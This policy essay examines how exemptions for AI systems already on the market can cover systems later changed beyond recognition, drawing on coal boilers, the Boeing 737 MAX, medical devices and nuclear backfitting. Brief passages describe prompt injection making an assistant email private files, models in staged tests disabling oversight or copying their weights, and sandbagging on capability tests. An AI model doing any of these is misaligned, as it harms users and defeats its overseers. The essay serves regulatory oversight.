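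These examples show that old systems can stay in use without any exemption from an AI law. No AI law had made replacing them more expensive, so we can't use them to estimate how much longer an exemption would make systems last. The EU's high-risk duties have not begun, so researchers cannot yet make the comparison that Bialek-Gregory and colleagues made for boilers. They will have trouble making it later without a register of exempt private systems.

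Systems for public authorities are probably among the slowest to change, but they face the 2030 deadline. The AI Act's exemption for private systems has no end date, and it will matter most for products that work well enough and gain little from newer technology. A company whose hiring tool ranks applicants by a simple formula could sell it unchanged for many years, while one whose tool would be much better with a new language model will probably install one and accept the new duties.

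Old software should also be easier to keep safe than old boilers, because a provider can correct a fault for all its customers in a day without touching any hardware. But, like Detroit Edison, a provider that fears losing its exemption cannot be sure which improvements count as a significant change. It might fix crashes and security holes, which are clearly maintenance, but put off retraining the model on more representative data. It might also divide a large improvement into small updates, much as utilities rebuilt their boilers part by part. The 6.1 percent fall in capital spending at coal plants suggests that such caution is real but may be modest, though nobody has measured it for AI.

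Putting off retraining can do harm even if the program never changes. Heutel found that a boiler twice as old emits about 10 percent more sulphur dioxide for the same fuel. An AI model's file does not wear out, but its training data becomes outdated. If a hiring tool was trained on CVs from 2025, its data contains no examples of qualifications that first appear in 2032, and it may rank people who have them too low. The harm of 0.6 in the example could then grow each year, while the owner's costs stay the same.

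### Cheap copies and released weights

The number of exempt software copies can grow, whereas the number of exempt boilers could only shrink because a utility cannot build another one under the same exemption. A software company can sell more copies of an exempt program at almost no cost, and recital 39 of the EU's Digital Omnibus supports treating those copies as exempt too. New customers therefore face the choice in the example even though they don't own an old system. Some of them will choose the exempt tool over a safer one if it costs less because its provider has no compliance costs to recover.

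Competition may limit how long exempt systems stay in use. Large employers often ask suppliers for evidence about bias and accuracy, and a provider that has completed a conformity assessment can show them the results. But customers who care mainly about price are more likely to buy the exempt version.

The example fits released model weights less well. Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without its developer. A utility that builds a new boiler usually closes the old one, but someone who downloads a new model can keep the old one on the same computer for almost nothing, so an exemption has no replacement to delay. Released weights also often have no single owner on whom a legislator could impose the extra 0.3 that made replacement worthwhile in the example.

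Withdrawing a published AI model can have little effect. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights came out in 2022, was trained on images from a LAION dataset. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to suspected child sexual abuse material and recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024, Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted it from its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Other people had already saved the files, and copies soon appeared elsewhere on the site.

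Most people who make pictures with AI have probably moved on to newer generators, which give better results. The people with the strongest reason to keep an old one want images that newer models block. If new models must have safeguards and old ones remain available without them, an old model may have fewer users over time but a larger share who misuse it. This is another way model weights differ from coal boilers, since people want the same electricity from an old plant as from a new one.

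## How an old approval can cover a changed system

Owners of exempt coal boilers rebuilt them part by part, and a software company can rebuild a product the same way in months. After enough updates, an old approval or exemption may cover a system that nobody has assessed.

An old approval often comes to cover a changed system through small, lawful updates made openly. For example, a provider improves its hiring tool every month, records each update and tells its customers. After three years, little of the original tool remains, though nobody planned this.

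A company may also design its changes to stay below a legal threshold, for instance by splitting a large update into several small ones. This can be lawful, but it defeats the purpose of the threshold. A company conceals a change when it misdescribes the change to the regulator or does not report it. Volkswagen concealed its diesel cars' real emissions with software that lowered emissions only during official tests.

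A list of updates may look the same in all these cases, so an investigator needs to know what the company intended and what it disclosed to tell them apart.

### Why checking each step can miss the total

Suppose, with invented figures, that an update makes a system legally new if it raises the rate of serious errors by more than 5 percent. A provider updates its tool every month, and each update raises the rate by 4 percent. If *E*₀ is the original error rate, the rate after *n* updates is

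*E*ₙ = *E*₀ × 1.04ⁿ.

A tool that began with 100 serious errors per 10,000 applicants makes 160 after a year and 256 after two years, although no single update exceeded the limit. If the law instead compared each version with the original and set a limit of 20 percent, the fifth update would exceed it. Ferrario and Hatherley's proposed rule for notifying users avoids the problem by measuring change from the date of installation. Chains of medical device clearances have the same weakness as the monthly updates, since each company usually compares its device with a recent one.

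The example exaggerates how quickly errors would build up, because real updates rarely all make a system worse. But updates that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. An office assistant that reads private files can do little harm if it cannot send anything out. One update lets it read web pages and another lets it send email. A stranger might now hide instructions in a web page that cause the assistant to email her the files. A reviewer who checked only the email function might find nothing wrong.

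### The Boeing 737 MAX and its 1967 certificate

A type certificate is a government's approval of an aircraft design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and amended that certificate in March 2017 to cover the 737 MAX. The MAX is the twelfth derivative of the original, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

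Under the American rule on changed aircraft, a manufacturer must normally show that the parts it changed, and any parts those changes affect, meet current standards. It can use an older standard if the change is not significant or does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the current standard would be impractical or add little safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules, some dating from 1967, some from Boeing's application in 2012 and others from the years between.

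One exception allowed Boeing to build the MAX without a cockpit system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Most newly certified airliners since 1982 have had such a system. Boeing argued that installing one in the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA accepted this. The usual argument about retrofit costs applied only loosely, because Boeing had not yet built any of these aircraft and the expense came from departing from the old design.

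Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep that design. It had been planning a new aircraft until American Airlines warned in 2011 that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing then decided to put larger engines on the existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper. It also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money and takes pilots off their normal flights. In a 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. By the time the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders.

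The new engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilots and relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

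Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns, then in March 2016 approved a version that also worked at low speeds. This version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the earlier one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to reflect the changes.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor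 reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

### What Boeing told reviewers and pilots

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. They warned in their minutes that presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of those who agreed was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who checked the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

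In 2012, Boeing had also tested how a pilot would respond if MCAS activated when it should not. The test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA, although the committee acknowledges that no rule required it to.

Hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016, the company asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

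The FAA knew something about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes how the information reached separate groups in fragments, so nobody could easily see what the system might do to the whole aircraft. The panel thought that FAA technical staff would probably have demanded further analysis if they had known the details.

In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with American prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. However, Boeing had made most of its changes to the aircraft over the previous 50 years openly.

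### Failures of the old approval, of disclosure and of delegated review

The last column of the table shows which failures a completely new type certificate might have prevented. These answers are judgements, since nobody can rerun the certification.

| Failure | Main source | Would a new type certificate have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The MAX lacked a modern alerting system | Inherited approval | Yes, because a new design would have needed one |
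| Reviewers did not examine the unchanged sensor together with MCAS | Inherited approval | Probably, because they would have had to assess the whole aircraft |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Boeing's engineering | Perhaps, if reviewers had looked closely enough |
| Boeing played down how new MCAS was | Disclosure | Partly, because Boeing would have had less reason to make the aircraft seem familiar |
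| Boeing withheld the 10-second test result | Disclosure | Probably not |
| FAA officials approved the change to the manual without knowing about the redesign | Disclosure, and poor communication within the FAA | Probably not |
| Boeing's authorised representatives did not pass on concerns | Delegated review | Probably not |

The inherited approval helps explain the sensor problem. Under the rule, reviewers examined changed parts and any parts those changes affected. The sensor was in neither group, but its readings could make MCAS dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine parts that affect the changed ones.

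The panel also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new type certificate. FAA staff had no doubt that the plane could use the old one. The guidance focused on large structural changes, so even software that altered the pilots' role did not count as "substantial". No criteria existed for deciding when a design had become too old to support modern safety improvements.

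A new certificate would not have solved every problem with the MAX. Boeing's 787 was a new design, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board found inadequate FAA oversight, flawed safety assumptions and failures by Boeing's authorised representatives. Investigators later found similar problems with the MAX.

Delegated review is common in aviation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider it unsafe in itself. But the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced specialists. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". An inherited approval makes oversight depend more on what these representatives report, because outside reviewers have less reason to examine the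 whole design.

The lesson about unchanged parts applies to software. A hiring tool's database may stay the same while a new language model starts using its contents differently. Somebody should then test the two together, which is much easier with software than with an aircraft.

Boeing had to apply before it could sell the MAX, so aircraft regulators knew that the design had changed and could ask questions. AI regulators may not get such notice, because the provider of an exempt hiring tool generally decides for itself whether an update is significant, and others might never learn that it made the decision.

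### The 2020 reform and a new exemption

Regulators reopened the MAX's old approval only after two crashes. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and the FAA required simulator training. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) covers the European regulator's own extended design review and its conditions for flights in the EU.

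In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The Act also gave the FAA more control over company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and required the agency to revisit the rule on changed aircraft.

The Act set a deadline for cockpit alerts too. After 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify another airliner without a modern alerting system, even if the airliner was a derivative of an older model. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached. Boeing argued that pilots who fly several versions of the 737 are safer if the cockpits are alike. This is a reasonable argument for a common design, but it can also justify keeping an outdated design indefinitely. Relatives of people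 who died in the crashes opposed extending the deadline.

In December 2022, Congress gave Boeing relief by exempting aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before 27 December 2020, a new cut-off date for the same family. In return, it required MAX aircraft to have an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Unlike the earlier exemption, this one also required retrofits, so older MAX aircraft must eventually have both features.

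### Avoiding the AI Act without breaking it

Boeing employees worried about the cost of presenting MCAS as new, and an AI provider could have similar worries about the EU's AI Act. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) cite estimates that complying could cost up to €400,000 and raise a project's development costs by up to 17 percent. They expect some companies to respond with "avoision", conduct that obeys the wording of a law but defeats its purpose.

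The taxonomy has three tiers. The table's past examples come from other fields because the Act is too new to have produced many.

| Tier | What a company might argue | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Act does not cover the system at all, for instance because a person makes the final decision | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops similar to genetically modified ones but outside the EU rules |
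| Exemptions | The system qualifies for an exemption, such as the one for scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
| Categories | The Act applies, but the system or company belongs in a less regulated category | Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules |

The categories tier includes staying below the threshold for a substantial modification. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company using a high-risk system might rewrite the system's instructions instead of retraining its model, then argue that the change was too small to make the company the provider. The legal definition of a substantial modification leaves less room for this argument than they imply, because it does not depend on how the company made the change. The argument could work better for an exempt system, since a company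 could claim that new instructions do not change the system's "design".

The exemptions tier mostly concerns research and open-source software, but the exemption for systems already on the market raises the same problem. A company could keep an old product's name and basic structure mainly to preserve its legal status.

Staying below a threshold can be legitimate. If a hospital decides against a risky modification to avoid a provider's duties, the law has probably worked. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. They describe their examples as hypotheses, with little documented so far, and courts may reject some of the arguments. One example, a model that deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous ability, seems closer to concealment because the regulator would receive misleading results.

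### AI that companies use internally

A company can also change a system it never sells. It might use its most capable model to write code or run experiments, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules treat such internal use. The table gives its findings as of January 2026, including those on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress.

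| Rules | Coverage of internal use | When developers must look again |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Probably covered once the company puts a system built on the model into use, unless it is solely for scientific research | When abilities change "materially", which the developer largely judges for itself |
| California's SB 53 | Covered if "extensive", a word the law does not define | Every quarter, with the developer deciding which changes matter in between |
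| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, but only for models with a link to New York | Much the same as in California |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developers may have to cooperate, but the ban on deployment applies only when a system leaves the company | No clear trigger for a system that changes gradually |

Kwon and Casper give an example of how the total change can escape notice. A company assesses a model in January. During February, the company trains the model a little every day, connects it to more tools and uses it for more of the company's work. By March the model may be able to do far more, but the company has treated every change as immaterial. The California and New York laws eventually require a quarterly report, but the company has to send only a summary, which the regulator may be unable to verify.

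Staff can also adapt one assessed model for several teams, and each version then develops separately. A company may come to rely on an experimental model gradually, so a duty that begins at "deployment" may have no clear starting point.

Regulators also have trouble finding these systems. The American bill would let officials request code and model weights, but they would have to know which company to ask. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal systems. The EU code calls for detailed reports on models that a company places on the market, but for models that stay inside the company, regulators mostly receive a general description of its safety procedures.

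Companies have legitimate reasons to keep internal work confidential, and an assessment after every experiment would make research very slow. The EU code partly addresses the problem by listing access to new tools and more computing power for running the model as possible reasons to update a safety report. This is better than waiting to update the report until a model is released under a new name. Kwon and Casper analyse the wording of the rules and do not show that any company has used these gaps to avoid oversight.

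### When a trusted project gains a stronger model

A hospital might use a record system for 15 years before the supplier replaces its simple risk formula with a language model. The supplier might then let the model read doctors' notes and draft prescriptions, later give it more computing power per patient to handle harder cases, and finally let it place some orders without asking a doctor. The product would keep its name, its contract and its place on the hospital's list of approved software.

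If this system was exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, several of these steps would probably count as significant changes and end the exemption, so the law as written is stricter than the scenario suggests. The danger in practice is that the supplier calls each step an ordinary update and nobody at the hospital asks whether the exemption still applies. The extra computing power is the hardest step to classify, because the supplier could add it without changing the model or the program around it.

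Parts of this scenario have already happened. In 2023, Epic began adding OpenAI's GPT-4 to its hospital record software to draft replies to patients' messages, and announced the change publicly. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model worse in an important way without changing its name. The 737 MAX shows that reviewers can miss a dangerous interaction between a new component and an old one, and that a company may play down a change to avoid scrutiny. None of these cases shows an AI provider using an old exemption to avoid a required assessment.

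Some providers will probably try to keep changed systems under their old approvals, because the AI Act makes a new assessment costly and leaves much of the initial judgement about whether one is needed to them. Utilities with exempt boilers had similar incentives. These incentives are weak evidence of how common the practice will be or how much harm it will do, since many updates will make products safer.

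A project can gain abilities one at a time while everyone assumes that somebody else has checked the result. This kind of carelessness is more likely than a company deliberately putting a dangerous model inside a popular old project because people trust it. The deliberate case is more alarming, but it is hypothetical. Public trust might discourage questions, as it can for an encyclopaedia or an archive, but a popular project also has many users who would notice strange behaviour. A company that wanted secrecy would probably find an obscure internal project more useful.

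The system itself might also try to stay in use. Users' attachment can keep a model available without the model doing anything to bring that about, as the campaign for GPT-4o showed. To stay in use deliberately, a model would have to act to preserve itself, have access to something that could help, and avoid being stopped by the people in charge. In staged tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024, some models tried to disable oversight or copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. The researchers had given the models a reason and an opportunity to do this, so the tests do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

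Some internal systems already have permission to change code or start training runs, which is the kind of access a model would need to avoid being replaced. An old approval would not give a model these permissions, but it could mean that fewer people check how the model uses them. There is no public case of a model using an old approval or a trusted name to avoid replacement. The possibility is still a reason to review permissions whenever a project receives a more capable model, and these reviews would also help with ordinary mistakes.

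### Warning signs

Hospitals, employers and regulators can look for signs that an approval no longer fits the system it covers:

- The approval documents describe a system that the people using it would not recognise.
- The supplier has replaced the underlying model, but nobody has repeated the original tests.
- The system has gained access to new data or permission to take new actions, and nobody has tested the combination.
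- Computing costs have risen much faster than the number of users.
- One update after another falls just below the limit for a new assessment.
- The company tells customers that a change is major and tells the regulator that it is minor.
- Employees raise safety concerns that never reach anyone outside the company.

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. Computing costs may rise because users upload longer documents, and a careful company may keep its updates small so that it can test each one. Conflicting descriptions of the same change are harder to explain innocently, and an investigator can look for them by comparing the company's sales material with what it told the regulator.

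## Ways to bring existing systems under new rules

Only legislators can end a legal exemption, although a hospital that notices an outdated approval can ask its supplier to repeat the tests. Legislators can set a date for the exemption to end, let a regulator order changes to old systems, or make approvals expire. They can also keep the exemption but make it harder to claim for systems that have since been changed, or lighten the rules for new systems so that fewer owners keep old ones. The EU has tried a deadline for medical devices, and American nuclear regulators have ordered changes to old reactors for decades.

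### A sunset date for old medical devices

A sunset date, such as the AI Act's 2030 deadline for public authorities, is easy to write into law but hard to carry out, because every owner needs an assessment at about the same time.

The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The new regulation requires better clinical evidence and closer checks by notified bodies, the organisations that assess riskier devices before sale. Devices with certificates under the old directives could stay on sale for a few years. The European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page records a first postponement in April 2020, which delayed the start of the new rules by a year, to 26 May 2021. The old certificates still had to expire by 26 May 2024.

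By late 2022 most manufacturers were going to miss the May 2024 deadline. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) counted 21,376 old certificates due to expire between January 2023 and the deadline, about 17,000 of them in the last five months. Manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. At that rate they would have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, and they did not expect to finish before December 2027. The EU had only 36 notified bodies for these devices, and approving a new one took an average of 842 days, so it could not add enough of them in time to clear the backlog. The Commission also blamed manufacturers, many of whom had not prepared.

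Manufacturers could not put more devices on the market without a valid certificate. The Commission feared shortages that would endanger patients, and it moved so quickly that it prepared no impact assessment for the postponement. The number of certificates was only a rough measure of the risk, since some manufacturers would have dropped old products anyway. But the fear had some basis, as members of the European Parliament said in a resolution of October 2024 that problems with the new rules had led to shortages.

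In 2023, EU legislators extended the deadline for existing medical devices to meet the new rules to 31 December 2027 for higher-risk devices and 31 December 2028 for the rest. DLA Piper's *Extended transition period gives medical device industry extra time* explains that only manufacturers that applied for assessment under the new rules by 26 May 2024 could benefit. According to the compliance firm Reed Tech, the device also had to present no unacceptable risk, and its design and purpose could not have changed significantly. The extension also abolished a separate date after which dealers would have had to stop selling old stock. Legislators have extended the separate deadlines for diagnostic tests too, and these now fall between 2027 and 2029, according to the law firm Crowell's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules*.

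Postponing one deadline makes the next less believable. Let *r* be the chance that a deadline holds, *L* what a company loses if it is not ready, and *s* what it saves by not preparing. Waiting pays if

*s* > *rL*.

A company that would save $200,000 by waiting and lose $1 million by missing the deadline should prepare only if it thinks the deadline has more than a 20 percent chance of holding. Every postponement lowers that estimate and leaves companies that prepared on time with costs their slower competitors put off. Requiring manufacturers to apply by May 2024 was a sensible response because it gave no extra time to companies that had done nothing.

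In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform. The evaluation behind it found that the regulation had caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays for patients, according to *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Under the proposal, an old device could stay on the market past the deadline if an expert panel confirmed that it was an "orphan" device, according to Mondaq's *From Complexity to Clarity*. Orphan devices serve small groups of patients, such as those with rare diseases, and may never earn enough to pay for a new assessment. The exemption would have no end date, but unlike the AI Act's exemption for private systems, it would require a review of the device.

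The reform is not yet law. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* describes a draft parliamentary report of July 2026 with more than 130 amendments, including one that would add a category of "niche" devices. The Romanian news site Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The full Parliament planned to vote in mid-December and then negotiate with the member states.

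The queue for assessors should be less of a problem for most AI systems, because providers in nearly all the listed sensitive uses assess their own products, though it could recur for AI in medical devices. The doubt about whether a deadline will hold applies equally to the AI Act, since the EU has already postponed the Act's duties for new systems once. The AI Act's authorities will also lack a count of the products about to reach the deadline, which the Commission had in 2022.

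### Retrofit orders and the nuclear backfitting rule

A regulator can instead tell the owners of existing systems to make a particular change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, calls this backfitting. Its guidelines describe backfitting as an inherent part of regulation, but one that needs a formal review first.

eCFR's *Backfitting*, the US government's online text of the rule, gives the test as it stood in July 2026. The NRC can normally require a backfit only if its analysis finds

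- a substantial increase in the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and
- direct and indirect costs that this increase justifies.

The cost condition resembles Shavell's comparison of old and new scrubbers. Because the increase in protection must also be substantial, the NRC may be unable to order a cheap change with a small benefit, even if the benefit exceeds the cost. This limit makes some sense because every order takes up engineers' time and can make a plant more complicated to run. The rule requires the NRC to consider that complexity, along with the cost of shutting the plant down, workers' exposure to radiation, the plant's age and the NRC's own resources.

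The NRC can skip the test to make a plant comply with its licence or existing rules, to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, or to redefine what protection is adequate. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC must order it whatever the cost, and can consider cost only when choosing between ways to achieve that protection. A great deal therefore depends on what the NRC considers adequate, which the backfitting rule does not define.

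In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A year later the NRC issued three orders to American plants. One required them to better protect portable emergency equipment, such as pumps, and to keep enough of it for every reactor and fuel pool on a site at once. Another required stronger vents on reactors similar in design to those at Fukushima. The third required instruments to measure the water level in spent fuel pools. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC finalizes guidance for post-Fukushima requirements* gives the deadline for all three as 31 December 2016.

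None of the orders had to pass the cost test. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders*, the commissioners described the equipment and the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so the exceptions to the test applied. They described the pool instruments only as "enhanced protection". In the order on the instruments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that they would substantially increase safety, then chose to exempt the order from the backfitting rule.

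So the rule did not prevent quick action after a disaster, but it had more influence once the urgency had passed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the equipment and instrument orders into general requirements more than eight years after the accident. The draft version would also have required plants to prepare for the floods and earthquakes estimated in newer studies. The commission's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* lists this among the parts the commissioners removed, along with compulsory drills and some training. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that they voted 3–2 along party lines, and that the two dissenters objected to leaving out the newer flood and earthquake data.

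The majority of commissioners at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) preferred to deal with flood and earthquake hazards plant by plant. The NRC can require a plant's owner to supply information, then decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. It told its staff to continue this approach and noted that much of the work on those hazards was complete. *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, places the decision in a series of moves to make sure that staff applied the backfitting rule properly. The majority had a point, because a plant beside a river faces different risks from one in a desert. But a general rule would have given the public one standard to hold every plant to, and would not have relied on the NRC to follow up each case.

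The rule may change, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is rewriting its regulations under a May 2025 executive order that called for final rules within 18 months.

An AI regulator could copy the basic design, requiring a minimum level of protection regardless of cost and applying a cost test to improvements beyond it. More orders would probably pass the test than for reactors, since most software is cheaper to change. Getting information would be harder. The NRC has licensed all of the roughly one hundred reactors in the United States and can demand answers from their owners, while a regulator who wants to order changes to exempt hiring tools must first find out who makes them.

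### Approvals that expire

Periodic renewal requires a company to show again that its product is acceptable. Certificates under the EU's medical device regulation last five years at most. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* explains that the proposed reform would generally remove this limit, though a notified body could still set one if it had good grounds. Periodic reviews and audits would continue, with their frequency depending on risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also proposed changes to renewal terms for reactor licences, which Power Magazine lists among 17 changes proposed together.

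The assessors' workload explains the EU's reason. With 21,376 certificates and a five-year limit, they would have to handle about 4,300 renewals a year. That is more than twice as many certificates as the notified bodies had issued under the new rules by October 2022. New products would have to wait in the same queue.

Reviewing certificates without setting an expiry date creates less work, but it keeps a product on sale when the assessor is late, which can leave patients with a bad device. If the certificate expires instead, the product leaves the market until someone renews it, which can deprive patients of a good device. It would therefore make sense to keep expiry dates for products where an undetected fault could kill.

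When a provider retrains its software every month, an annual renewal that only reruns the original tests could cost less and catch more changes than a full assessment every five years.

### A register with a fixed baseline

Anyone who claims an exemption would have to list the system, its purpose and the date of its first sale in a public register. The provider would also deposit a record of the system as it was on the cut-off date, so that a regulator could compare later versions with it.

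The baseline could include a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in a model gives a different hash, so the hash shows whether the file has changed but not whether the change matters. To help judge that, the baseline also needs results on a fixed set of test cases. It should also list what the system can do without a person's approval, because a provider can let an unchanged model start sending emails or stopping payments. If a hiring tool relies on another company's language model, the tool's provider may have no file to hash, but it can still rerun the tests.

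Providing this baseline takes little effort for a provider that knows its own product. To protect trade secrets, a provider could give the baseline to the authority in confidence and publish only a summary. The register would let regulators determine whether an exempt system has changed significantly, which they currently cannot do, and estimate how many assessors a future deadline would require.

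Registers work badly when nobody enforces them. The British government told departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by January. Legislators could address this by making registration a condition of the exemption, so that an unregistered system counts as new. A long register can also contain little useful information, like the American inventory of 62,000 chemicals about which the EPA knew little, which is a reason to require test results in each entry.

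### A limit on cumulative change

With a baseline, a regulator can limit how far a system drifts in total. Nuclear regulation has a rule on small changes that offers a partial model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) adopted a "minimal increase principle", under which a plant's owner can make a change without asking permission if it raises risks no more than minimally. Industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed puts a number on this for radiation doses in an accident. A single change may use up at most 10 percent of the gap between the current estimated dose and the legal limit. If *G*₀ is the original gap, the gap after *n* changes is at least

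*G*ₙ = *G*₀ × 0.9ⁿ.

Suppose the estimated dose is 50, the limit is 100, and each change can add up to a tenth of the remaining gap. The first change can then add 5 and the second 4.5. After ten changes the dose is at most about 83, and no number of changes can take it past 100. If monthly updates to a hiring tool each add 4 percent to its errors, there is no similar limit on the total increase.

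The owner has still used up about two thirds of the safety margin without asking anyone. A cap on the total change from the original, such as 20 percent more serious errors, would be stricter. For AI, the cap should count only deterioration, since a provider should not lose its exemption for making a tool fairer. It should also apply separately to each important group of users, so that gains for one cannot offset losses for another. The provider would have to test every version, though it can automate much of that work. A predetermined change plan sets similar limits for an assessed system, but an exempt system has no plan, so it needs the baseline.

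An assistant can also gain a new ability, such as permission to send email, without its error rate rising. A cap on errors therefore has to be paired with a separate duty to report new permissions.

### Triggers based on capability or use

A law can apply whenever someone puts a system to a sensitive use, regardless of the system's age, as the US federal memorandum does for agencies. It can also apply once a model has certain abilities or reaches a threshold on a proxy measure for them. Either approach removes the advantage of selling a system before the law takes effect.

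Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticize both. Ability is usually estimated from the computing power used in training. Their main counterexample is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger ones at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Models of this type also improve when they get more computing power to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. It is also unclear what to count when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, or restarts a failed run halfway through.

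Legislators could write a law that covers models with specific dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and that developers would have a reason not to look for them. The second objection is serious for old models, because a developer that doesn't retest one won't find anything that would bring it under the law.

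HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, is an example of a trigger based on use. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill's definition of a decision included small choices along the way, so a shop that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. This example is a good argument against a very broad definition, but a weaker one against a short list of uses such as ranking applicants or scoring benefit claims, because legislators can describe those uses more precisely than everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

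### Duties that follow the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking, where a failure inside the company can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, and contrast it with medicines, which do not change after they leave the factory.

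Regular reporting suits older systems because nobody has to decide whether a model is new. A company would report at set intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model, old or new, that it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests it had run. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to increase abilities or risks substantially, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

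The same duties could address risks that no single model poses. Suppose a company has a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two combined might not be. A company could also let a rival state steal its training methods, which a rule about models would not cover.

California's SB 53 uses a model's size to determine when its rules apply and places duties on the model's developer. Before the law passed, Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

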